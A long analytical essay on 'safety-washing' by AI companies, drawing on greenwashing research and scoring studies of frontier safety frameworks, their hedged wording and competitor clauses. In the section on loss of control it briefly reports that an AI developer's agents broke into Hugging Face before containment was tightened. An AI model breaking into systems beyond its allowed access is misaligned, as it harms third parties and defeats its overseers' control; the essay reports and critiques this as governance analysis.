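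When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had taken a backseat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. If he was right, and the company kept citing the team as proof that it took safety seriously, the team would resemble Vaintrob's example of a safety team that gets publicity but has little power. But a shortage of computing power doesn't show what management intended. Management may have meant to support the team and later changed its priorities. That would be bad, but it would be safety-washing only if the company kept taking credit for the support.

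The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a pledge so vague that it is hard to see what conduct would break it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on these pledges, had to supply its own test, which is whether the company empowers a trust and safety team that it explicitly mentions. A critic who compares only the pledge and the conduct will probably fail to show a gap, and would do better to look at what else the company said. If its executives told legislators that the pledge guaranteed the safety team a veto, and the team had none, the critic can compare the definite impression they gave with the facts.

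So the charge of safety-washing is hardest to prove against the vaguest documents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to improve what companies write.

**True research, publicised selectively.** Chevron's butterfly preserve shows that a company can mislead without making a false statement. The butterflies are real, but publicising them suggests that the preserve is typical of how Chevron treats the environment, and Chevron knows from its other conduct that it isn't.

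An AI company might publish an excellent paper on detecting deception in models and promote it for months, while spending almost nothing else on safety. The quality of the paper is no defence against the charge of safety-washing, because the false impression is about the company. But promoting your best work is normal. Universities do it, and nobody concludes that all their papers are that good. The charge holds only if the publicity suggests that the paper is representative of the company's safety work, for example by presenting it as the reason to trust the company's next model. The case is much stronger if the company ran the same detection method on that model, got a bad result and left it out, because it is then very hard to believe that nobody knew the publicity was misleading.

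### A study of 75 company texts

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is the most systematic recent study of the impression these texts create. The three researchers, from Penn State and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies chosen for their widely used chatbots. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results and filtered out irrelevant pages. They finished collecting documents in July 2025.

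The resulting set contains 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research documents. The quoted texts include OpenAI's charter, a Google policy on prohibited uses and two Anthropic posts about its Responsible Scaling Policy, but none of the safety frameworks themselves.

The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language establishes power and makes some arrangements seem natural. Two of them developed codes, or labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". They tested the codes on samples from each company and revised them, and then one researcher coded all 75 documents. A further round of coding covered style and metaphor, and the team compared the patterns across companies.

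De and colleagues found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who answers for harm. The companies support regulation but want it narrow. Anthropic asks for rules "as surgical as possible". The companies also present themselves as indispensable experts, compare AI to nuclear power and aviation, and describe safety as impossible to complete before release. OpenAI says there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues argue that this emphasis on unpredictability gives the companies leeway for failures.

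It might do that, but an honest developer would say the same thing if it were true. De and colleagues acknowledge that they had no internal documents, that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise, and that the texts may not reflect how safety practices operate. They suggest ethnographic work with developers inside the companies.

On the charge of safety-washing, the study is useful evidence about the impression. It didn't observe conduct, so it can't show a gap there, and it can't show what anybody knew. De and colleagues sometimes write as though it could, as when they say that talk of participation "often masks symbolic—rather than substantive—engagement". To support "masks", they would need to know how much engagement there was and who was hiding it.

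Google wrote that leaving some contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic. De and colleagues interpret this as reinforcing Google's authority, since treating those cases as exceptional leaves Google in charge of routine ones. They may be right, but if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as constructing authority, it is hard to imagine what Google could have written that would be evidence against their interpretation.

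### Objections to making the charge

A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that greenwashing is easier to establish than safety-washing, because people can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter feared that the word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with the speaker's favourite approach. For example, someone who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy might work on biased or unreliable systems because those seem like the real danger, and it would be unfair to call that work safety-washing.

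Vaintrob replied that she didn't want more bludgeons, though she doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane food was as well known as the commenter implied. She also distinguished people who work on bias because they think it matters from those who choose it because it is an easier thing to call safety. I think the distinction is right, but it depends on motive, which outsiders can see least well.

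A better safeguard is to judge a company's work against its own claims. If a company says it is reducing bias and does so, a critic who thinks it should be preventing extinction disagrees with its priorities, perhaps rightly, but has no grounds to accuse it of safety-washing. If the company says the same work protects humanity from extinction, she can ask for its evidence. She should also say beforehand what would clear the company. It would help if internal messages showed that staff believed the claim, or if the company had corrected it promptly and voluntarily. If she would dismiss those as public relations too, her charge is unfalsifiable and readers can ignore it.

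The other objection is about incentives. Suppose one company publishes ten specific safety goals and misses three, while a rival publishes none. If critics accuse only the first of safety-washing, both will learn to publish less. They might also learn to publish vaguely, which is in one way worse, because a regulator can more easily notice that a document is missing than that it is vague.

Vaintrob's point about incentives, by contrast, is a reason to make the charge, because if nobody ever does, companies can get credit for safety work without doing it. Critics can reduce the conflict between these two concerns by criticising silence at least as harshly as a missed goal, and by treating companies that report their own misses more gently than those that conceal them. I don't think this fully solves the problem. A cautious lawyer will still notice that a specific promise gives critics more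 grounds for accusation than a vague one, and careful critics can't do much about careless ones.

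## What research on greenwashing shows about corporate pledges

Safety frameworks date only from 2023, so there is little record of how companies treat them. Companies have made environmental pledges for decades, and researchers have compared some of those pledges with the pollution that followed. The results are discouraging for pledges that nobody checks, but some kinds of pledge do better than others.

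### Decoupling

Much of the research on greenwashing builds on an older theory. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them to, which would explain why so many have elaborate policies they don't follow. A hospital with the expected departments and procedures looks responsible, which helps it attract money and support even if the procedures do nothing for its patients.

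The procedures may also interfere with the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outside groups want incompatible things. An organisation could refuse to adopt the policy and lose support, or follow it rigidly and work badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations instead decouple, adopting a formal policy while leaving daily practice unchanged. To maintain this separation, managers set vague goals, delegate to professionals and avoid inspections. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate because they find it easier to trust an organisation than to inspect it.

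An organisation's practice can diverge from its policy without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan called the good faith inside such organisations "in no way fraudulent", since staff who believe in the policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. This matters for the charge of safety-washing, at least as an accusation of bad faith, because a critic may find a large gap between a company's safety framework and its practice that nobody there knew about because nobody had looked.

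Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find results hard to judge, and gave research and development units as one example. An AI company is largely such a unit. They also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar policies but quite different practices, so the resemblance between AI companies' frameworks doesn't show that the companies behave alike. But their paper is theoretical and uses examples only as illustrations, so it doesn't show how common decoupling is.

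### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the American chemical industry was already poor, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash reviewed trade associations' environmental codes and found that these codes emerged in industries that citizens and governments saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

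Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no pollution targets. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

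King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which gave them 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill would count as an emergency, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that amount.

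The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in their lines of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a smokescreen. Outsiders can learn something from differences in how companies respond to public pressure, but when all the companies sign the same code, it is harder to tell the bad ones from the good.

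The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, they found that the programme had no significant effect, though this test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

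The programme may still have achieved something. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before while members kept to their old pace, possibly because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies that hadn't joined. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. By 2002, the industry had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

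The American nuclear power industry had more success with self-regulation. Its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in 1994 that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. As King and Lenox recount, fewer companies were involved, regulation kept them from competing as hard, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish anyone who shirked. INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member. The commission then inspected the member, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

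### Reporting the harmless part

A company can also mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this for 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. For each company, they took the share of its relevant environmental indicators that it disclosed, then subtracted the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators covered.

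In their example, a railroad company has 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage the company does, because the five it leaves out are among the worst. Its score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. Any score above zero means the company has favoured figures for its less harmful pollution.

Marquis and colleagues found that dirtier companies hid less than cleaner ones, especially in countries with more exposure to scrutiny and global norms. They think this is because environmental groups and journalists watch the dirtiest companies most closely, and a company that expects to get caught has a reason to be candid. In a draft of the paper, the number of environmental groups in a country had no overall effect on how selective companies were in what they disclosed, but the difference between dirty and clean companies was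 larger where there were more such groups, which fits this explanation.

The measure has two weaknesses. A company that discloses nothing scores zero, the same as one that discloses everything. The researchers also relied on a data firm, Trucost, that estimated each company's environmental damage from its revenues in different industries, rather than on direct observations of pollution.

The arithmetic is still useful for reading a system card. If a developer reports on 22 of the 27 dangers it could have tested for, it matters a great deal which five are missing. But there is no agreed set of weights for the dangers of an AI model.

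### Vague commitments and rising emissions

In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model, ClimateBERT, to measure how vague companies' climate disclosures were. They trained it on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports, then ran it on 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies for the years 2010 to 2020. The model picked out paragraphs that contained climate commitments or actions and labelled each one specific or non-specific. A paragraph counted as specific if it gave "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets", according to a passage from the paper quoted in IPE, a pensions magazine.

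The "cheap talk index" is the number of non-specific commitments divided by the total number of commitments. A company with 40 commitments, 30 of them non-specific, scores 0.75. The index isn't quite a measure of what economists mean by cheap talk, since a company can also make a specific claim at no cost, though readers can check it more easily.

Between 2017 and 2020, companies with a higher score, meaning that a larger share of their commitments was vague, increased their total emissions more than comparable companies did. So pledges can predict conduct, and their wording can help show which ones will. However, Bingler and colleagues found no significant relationship over the whole period from 2010 to 2020, and companies with more specific commitments may still have increased their emissions, only more slowly than their peers. The result also does not show that writing a specific pledge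 causes a company to pollute less. Perhaps companies that already have a plan find it easier to be specific, in which case specific wording would be useful evidence of a plan even if adopting that wording would not lead a company to make one.

The same researchers looked at three outside initiatives. Companies that publicly supported a set of recommendations on climate disclosure were no less vague than others, and in several analyses they were vaguer. Companies that had announced a science-based target, which a third party verifies, were about as vague as those without one. Companies that large investors had singled out for direct pressure through the Climate Action 100+ campaign were less vague.

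*Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which also used language models, studied 828 US companies and found that quantitative targets such as net-zero pledges had little to do with the tone of a company's reports. A serious tone therefore isn't much help in predicting whether a report contains specific targets.

### When the targets fell due

A pledge with a deadline can fail visibly. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed up 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets ending in 2020. Of these, 88 failed, and the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared. Even if the remaining 633 all met their targets, some may have picked targets they expected to meet anyway, and the pandemic probably helped others by cutting travel and production in 2020.

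Finnair's target was one of those that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention it. By then, Finnair had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant stock market reaction and no significant change in the tone of media coverage or in the companies' environmental scores. Yet when companies first announced their targets, coverage became more favourable and their ratings for social and environmental responsibility rose.

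The press covered only about 3% of failures, so a company that never intended to meet its target had little to fear from announcing one. Targets disappeared more than three times as often as they failed, which suggests that readers of any pledge should worry more that the company will stop mentioning its target than that it will announce missing it.

### Talk that runs ahead of practice

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that critics are too quick to condemn gaps between a company's words and its conduct, because such gaps can stimulate improvement in corporate social responsibility (CSR). When a company describes itself as better than it is, this can raise what its staff and the public expect from it, and the company may then have to improve to meet those expectations.

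Anthropic made a similar argument when it described its first safety policy as a forcing function. Lisa Koep's interviews with corporate social responsibility (CSR) professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US provide some support for it. According to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*, she found that public statements trigger action inside companies and make them accountable to outsiders. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". But these professionals have an interest in believing that their statements matter, and interviews can't show how often companies' practices caught up with their statements.

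The theory needs conditions, or it would excuse every broken promise. The executive's comment implies that somebody has to remember the statement and be able to embarrass the company with it. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this condition is often not met. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article about how staff respond, adds another. An organisation that keeps trying to persuade itself of its own virtue attracts its members' attention and scrutiny at first, but if it carries on in the same way, the tension between talk and practice leads them to disengage. As its subtitle indicates, the article favours a move towards "agonistic" rhetoric, meaning talk that allows open disagreement. In a company, this would probably mean that employees can say the goal is unmet without being treated as disloyal.

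The company also has to present its aspirations as aspirations. Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* counts goals and ideals that an organisation "cannot yet live up to" among CSR aspirations. If a company says it hopes to have a safeguard by next year, its staff have a goal to work towards. Claiming that the safeguard already exists gives them something to hide, and outsiders may rely on protection that doesn't exist.

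Aspirational talk and decoupling look the same when a company first publishes a goal, because practice falls short of the words in both, but they differ in what happens next. If Christensen and colleagues are right about a particular company, the gap should narrow, and readers should be able to trace some of the improvement to people who used the statement to argue about budgets or deadlines.

### Tests that carry over to AI

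The most direct lesson for readers of safety frameworks is to look for specific targets. Bingler and colleagues found that specific commitments were associated with better conduct, at least for some years, while Responsible Care shows how little a company has to do to comply with a code that requires only progress. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to "ongoing reduction" than to a numerical target. A framework could instead specify how many hours of expert attack a safeguard must withstand, which would be a target the company could fail to meet.

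Interim dates matter because companies can replace a distant target before it falls due, as Finnair did. None of these studies tested interim dates directly, but if a company has to report every few months, readers who remember the last report will see when it drops a target. Anthropic's regular risk reports do well by this standard.

Companies with science-based targets had a third party verify them, but were about as vague as everyone else. Approving a target at the start is different from checking later whether the company met it. For an AI company, a useful outsider would be able to confirm that, before a release, staff ran the tests its framework calls for. King and Lenox think a code's enforcers need to be informed outsiders, because insiders may protect each other and uninformed outsiders can't tell who is cheating. Anthropic grades itself on its roadmap goals, which has the same weakness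 as the chemical companies' annual self-assessments, although publishing the grades helps.

Sanctions can come from outside the industry. Antitrust law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members, and in a later summary of the research, King says that effective programmes rely on pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation. This fits the record of INPO, which was backed by a regulator, and of the companies that Climate Action 100+ targeted.

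Finally, a good framework would specify who has to be told when the company misses a commitment, how soon, and whether work stops in the meantime. If it leaves this out, readers should keep a copy and check it against the next version, because the most common bad outcome for the 2020 targets was that they disappeared.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between climate pledges and AI safety pledges is that emissions are a physical quantity, which researchers know roughly how to estimate. There is no comparable measure of how much a company has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. Reported emissions still need some care, because, as *Emission Impossible* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) explains, recent progress owes a lot to companies buying renewable energy certificates and similar instruments, and not only to cleaner grids.

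King and Lenox had this problem on a smaller scale. They left accidents out of their scores because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. They also warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and the chemical industry was one of the most measured.

Suppose a careful AI company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful company has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has about a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio in favour of the careful company is only about 1.1, so a decade without a catastrophe would barely change an observer's estimate of whether a company is careful.

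That leaves readers to judge AI companies mainly by what they do to prevent a catastrophe, such as running tests and securing model weights. Responsible Care also set standards for what companies did rather than what they achieved, which made it easy to comply on paper. INPO is a more encouraging precedent because it too dealt with rare accidents. But engineers understood fairly well how nuclear plants fail, and AI companies face much stronger competition than regulated power utilities did.

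King and Lenox compared about 1,500 companies, and Bingler and colleagues compared about as many. Only twelve AI safety frameworks have been published, too few for a convincing regression on whether companies with stricter frameworks behave better, so the evidence will have to come from following individual companies closely.

AI companies have a better reason to be sincere than the chemical companies did. Pollution hurt the chemical companies mostly through their reputations, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by working on public perception instead of on the pollution. A serious AI catastrophe could directly harm the people who run the company that caused it. Some safety work should therefore be worth doing even without outside scrutiny, though a company still bears only a small part of the harm and gets most of the profit from taking the risk.

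The last difference is in the consequences of failure. A company that misses an emissions target can meet it three years late, and a regulator who sees many companies miss theirs can tighten the rules. The chemical industry had about a decade of emissions data to learn from, and it changed its programme after researchers showed that the programme wasn't working. With the worst AI risks, a single failure may be irreversible, and there might be nobody left to impose a penalty or learn from it. Sanctions for AI companies therefore have to apply to failures that come well before a catastrophe, such as a skipped test or a late report.

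## Hedged and discretionary wording in safety frameworks

A company that releases a model untested breaks a commitment if it wrote in its safety framework that it "will" test the model before release, but not if it wrote that it "may". Much of the wording in safety frameworks is closer to "may" than to "will", and it takes several forms.

### How frameworks leave room

The examples from companies other than OpenAI come from 2025 versions of their frameworks, as quoted in the scoring study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026).

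The simplest hedge is a discretionary verb such as "may". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave the system running through such a risk without breaking its word. Google DeepMind listed safeguards that its response to a dangerous capability "may include". A list of options like that can be useful to engineers, and "may" does less harm there than in a statement about whether the company will act at all.

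A company can also commit firmly to a standard but leave it undefined. Meta planned to reduce risks to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate", and OpenAI likewise left "sufficiently minimize" undefined. Many frameworks set their capability thresholds at "meaningful uplift", a meaningful increase in what a malicious user could do, without defining how much is meaningful. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a measurable standard for safeguards might require that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed. They found no standard of this kind in any of the twelve frameworks.

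Companies can also promise to develop a safeguard later. Google DeepMind wrote of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". OpenAI's framework described in detail how the company would secure models at its High threshold but not at Critical, and that version was still in force when Astra approached Critical in August 2026. OpenAI therefore probably had to work out much of the detail while the model was already on its servers. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

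Companies do sometimes adopt measures they have deferred. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Safety cases are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them and gave no date. On 18 November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. That was quick, but because OpenAI had set no deadline, even a two-year wait would not have been late.

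### Competitor clauses

Some frameworks tie a company's precautions to what its rivals do. OpenAI added a clause of this kind in April 2025, for the case where another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed
- publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment
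- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

An outsider can easily check the public acknowledgement and might be able to compare the two companies' safeguards if both published enough about them. But OpenAI itself judges whether the other two conditions are met. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

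The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

Meta used a marginal-risk clause, which measures a model's danger against what is already possible without it. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Under the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

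Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to write malware, a company that blocks the same requests protects few people and hinders legitimate security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Small increases in risk add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careless release creates a 5% chance of a severe attack each year. Five other companies then relax their safeguards, and each correctly calculates that this adds 0.2 percentage points. Each could honestly call its own contribution too small to be meaningful, but together they have raised the risk from 5% to 6%. Each has also lowered the baseline that the others use. If the careless company later fixes its model, the five that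 relaxed become the main danger. None of OpenAI's four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its old safeguards when that happens.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management and is critical of current frameworks. They measured the frameworks against a standard based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Three of the six researchers had helped write that standard.

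They turned it into 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the overall score, and the criteria within a group have different weights. On each criterion a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter, and 50% means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. Hedged wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

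Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can see where it disagrees.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%.

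| Company | Overall | Risk tolerance | Loss-of-control safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 30% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 2% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |
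| Median | 18% | 7% | 6% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 23% | 38% |

The scores apply to Anthropic's May 2025 policy (version 2.2) and to the frameworks from OpenAI (April 2025), Meta (February 2025), xAI (August 2025) and Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025). The scoring ended before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't apply to the current version. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

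Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately aspirational standard, taken from industries that had decades to develop their practices, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to a failing exam grade. The ranking is more informative than the scores themselves, but it compares what companies wrote, not what they did. Meta ranks slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that also covers companies' other safety work, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary phrases. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

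The scores also do not measure whether a provision is good. A company can earn points for a clearly defined capability threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

### Risk tolerance and loss of control

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. A complete one includes both a size of harm and a probability. The study's example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

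No company fully defined how much risk it would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm was too high. A reader can't tell whether it would accept a chance of one in a hundred or only one in a million. xAI gave a figure for misuse, of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but didn't say how much risk of losing control of a model it would tolerate. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe".

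Meta got the highest risk-tolerance score, 22%. It received 75% for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, 10% for attaching probabilities to them and 0% for a fully numerical tolerance. These count about equally and average 28%, and that average has a weight of 80% in the score. The other 20% depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance, for instance by consulting regulators, and Meta received 0% for that.

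If a framework doesn't state how much risk the company will tolerate, an "acceptable" risk is in practice whatever remains after the company applies its chosen safeguards. Outsiders then can't argue that the company accepted more risk than it said it would.

The median score for loss of control, where the danger comes from a model's own actions rather than a person misusing it, is 6%. Companies mostly described research. Anthropic committed to developing an "affirmative case" that its models were safe without explaining how it would do so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for listing five properties that its safeguards should ensure, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but it gave no way to measure them.

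Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model won't act against its developers, so some of this vagueness is unavoidable. But a company can still be specific about its precautions. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. An inspector could check whether a company does this. A rule of this kind needed no scientific breakthrough, but OpenAI tightened its containment only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

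### Rewriting a hedged sentence

In the same post, OpenAI says it evaluates whether a model's protections are sufficient at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. It adds that "Our determinations may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group", the internal body that advises its leadership. The word "may" is a hedge, since the sentence would be true whether the group reviewed every decision or none.

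A checkable version might read:

> Before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, our Safety Advisory Group will review the evidence that the model's safeguards are sufficient and record whether it finds them sufficient. If our leadership goes ahead without a review or against the group's advice, it will record its reasons. Within 30 days of a model's release, we will publish the date and outcome of each review and any reasons leadership recorded.

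After a release, an outsider could then verify:

- whether OpenAI published the information within 30 days
- whether it listed a review for both moves
- whether the date it gave for the second review was before the release
- whether the group agreed and, if it didn't, what reasons the leadership gave.

She would still have to trust OpenAI about the dates and the group's conclusions, unless someone with access to the company confirmed them. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them access to some of its internal systems, documents and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They are assigned to examine how the models behave and whether the safeguards and evaluations work. Checking whether OpenAI followed its own review procedure would be a small addition. But even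 an evaluator with full access who found that the group had reviewed nothing could not call that a breach of the original sentence.

OpenAI would give up very little flexibility under the rewritten version. Its leadership could still overrule the group, skip it in an emergency or release any model it liked, as long as it disclosed this afterwards. "Sufficient" is still undefined, and defining it would be much harder, because OpenAI would need a measure of risk that it trusts.

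### From vague wording to motive

Defenders of hedged wording say that companies are writing about models that don't exist yet. A company that names a safeguard today may find in a year that it doesn't work, or that a better one is available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document for legal compliance, explains that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect OpenAI's "evolving practices". Some defenders add that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, if crossing a threshold automatically triggers an expensive safeguard, testers have a reason to find that the model is just below the threshold.

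Stelling and colleagues partly agree, concluding that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn about risk management than to helping outsiders hold them to account. They add that flexible wording may be appropriate for learning. A company can therefore hedge its framework and still use it in its work.

OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is some evidence that a framework with many hedges can guide a company. But the provisions that mattered, a description of Critical cyber capability and a rule that safeguards are due during development, were among the framework's more definite ones, so the case gives little reason to think that the hedges helped.

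Comparing companies is a better test of the uncertainty defence. If one company can write a specific provision, scientific uncertainty can't fully explain why another doesn't. For example, Anthropic specified how often it would test its models in both time and computing power. Naver committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft to re-evaluating models at least every six months. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on the criterion for testing frequency. They may have had sensible schedules internally, but they could have published them. Across the four groups of criteria, the gap between the median and the best provisions was widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, and narrowest in risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet.

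The 54% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If twelve students each knew the answers to a random half of the questions in an exam, each would score about 50%, but combining their best answers would give a score close to 100%, because at least one student would have the right answer to almost every question. That wouldn't show that any of them was holding back. Taking the highest of twelve scores also selects the cases where the scorers happened to be generous.

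Strong wording may also be easier for some companies to adopt than for others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold can easily make strong promises about what it will do when they reach one. This objection applies well to pauses and expensive security, but much less to testing intervals, since Anthropic, one of the five, scored 100% on that criterion.

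So vagueness about some subjects is stronger evidence than vagueness about others. Suppose a reader gives even odds to the operational and hedged-statement readings. She thinks a company would leave its safeguards against loss of control unspecified with a probability of 90% on the operational reading and 95% on the other. Finding them unspecified lowers her probability for the operational reading from 50% to about 49%. She thinks a missing testing schedule is 40% likely on the operational reading, because a company that operates by its framework would need a schedule anyway, and 80% likely on the other. Finding the schedule missing lowers her probability for the operational reading from 50% to 33%. These numbers are invented, but most readers would probably agree on the direction.

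A reader who halves her odds that a safety framework is a sincere plan when she sees one "may" shouldn't halve them again for each further "may", because one cautious lawyer could have added them all. Even a sincere company has a reason to let its lawyers edit the text, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

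## Changes of wording and tone between versions

Vagueness in a company's safety framework is harder to defend when an earlier version was more precise. Defenders of a vague first version can say that nobody yet knew how to be more precise, but that is harder to argue once the company has written firmer text and then weakened it. Comparing versions also lets critics judge a company against its own earlier text instead of a standard borrowed from aviation or banking.

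### xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their scoring study, so the researchers could see how the changes affected the scores.

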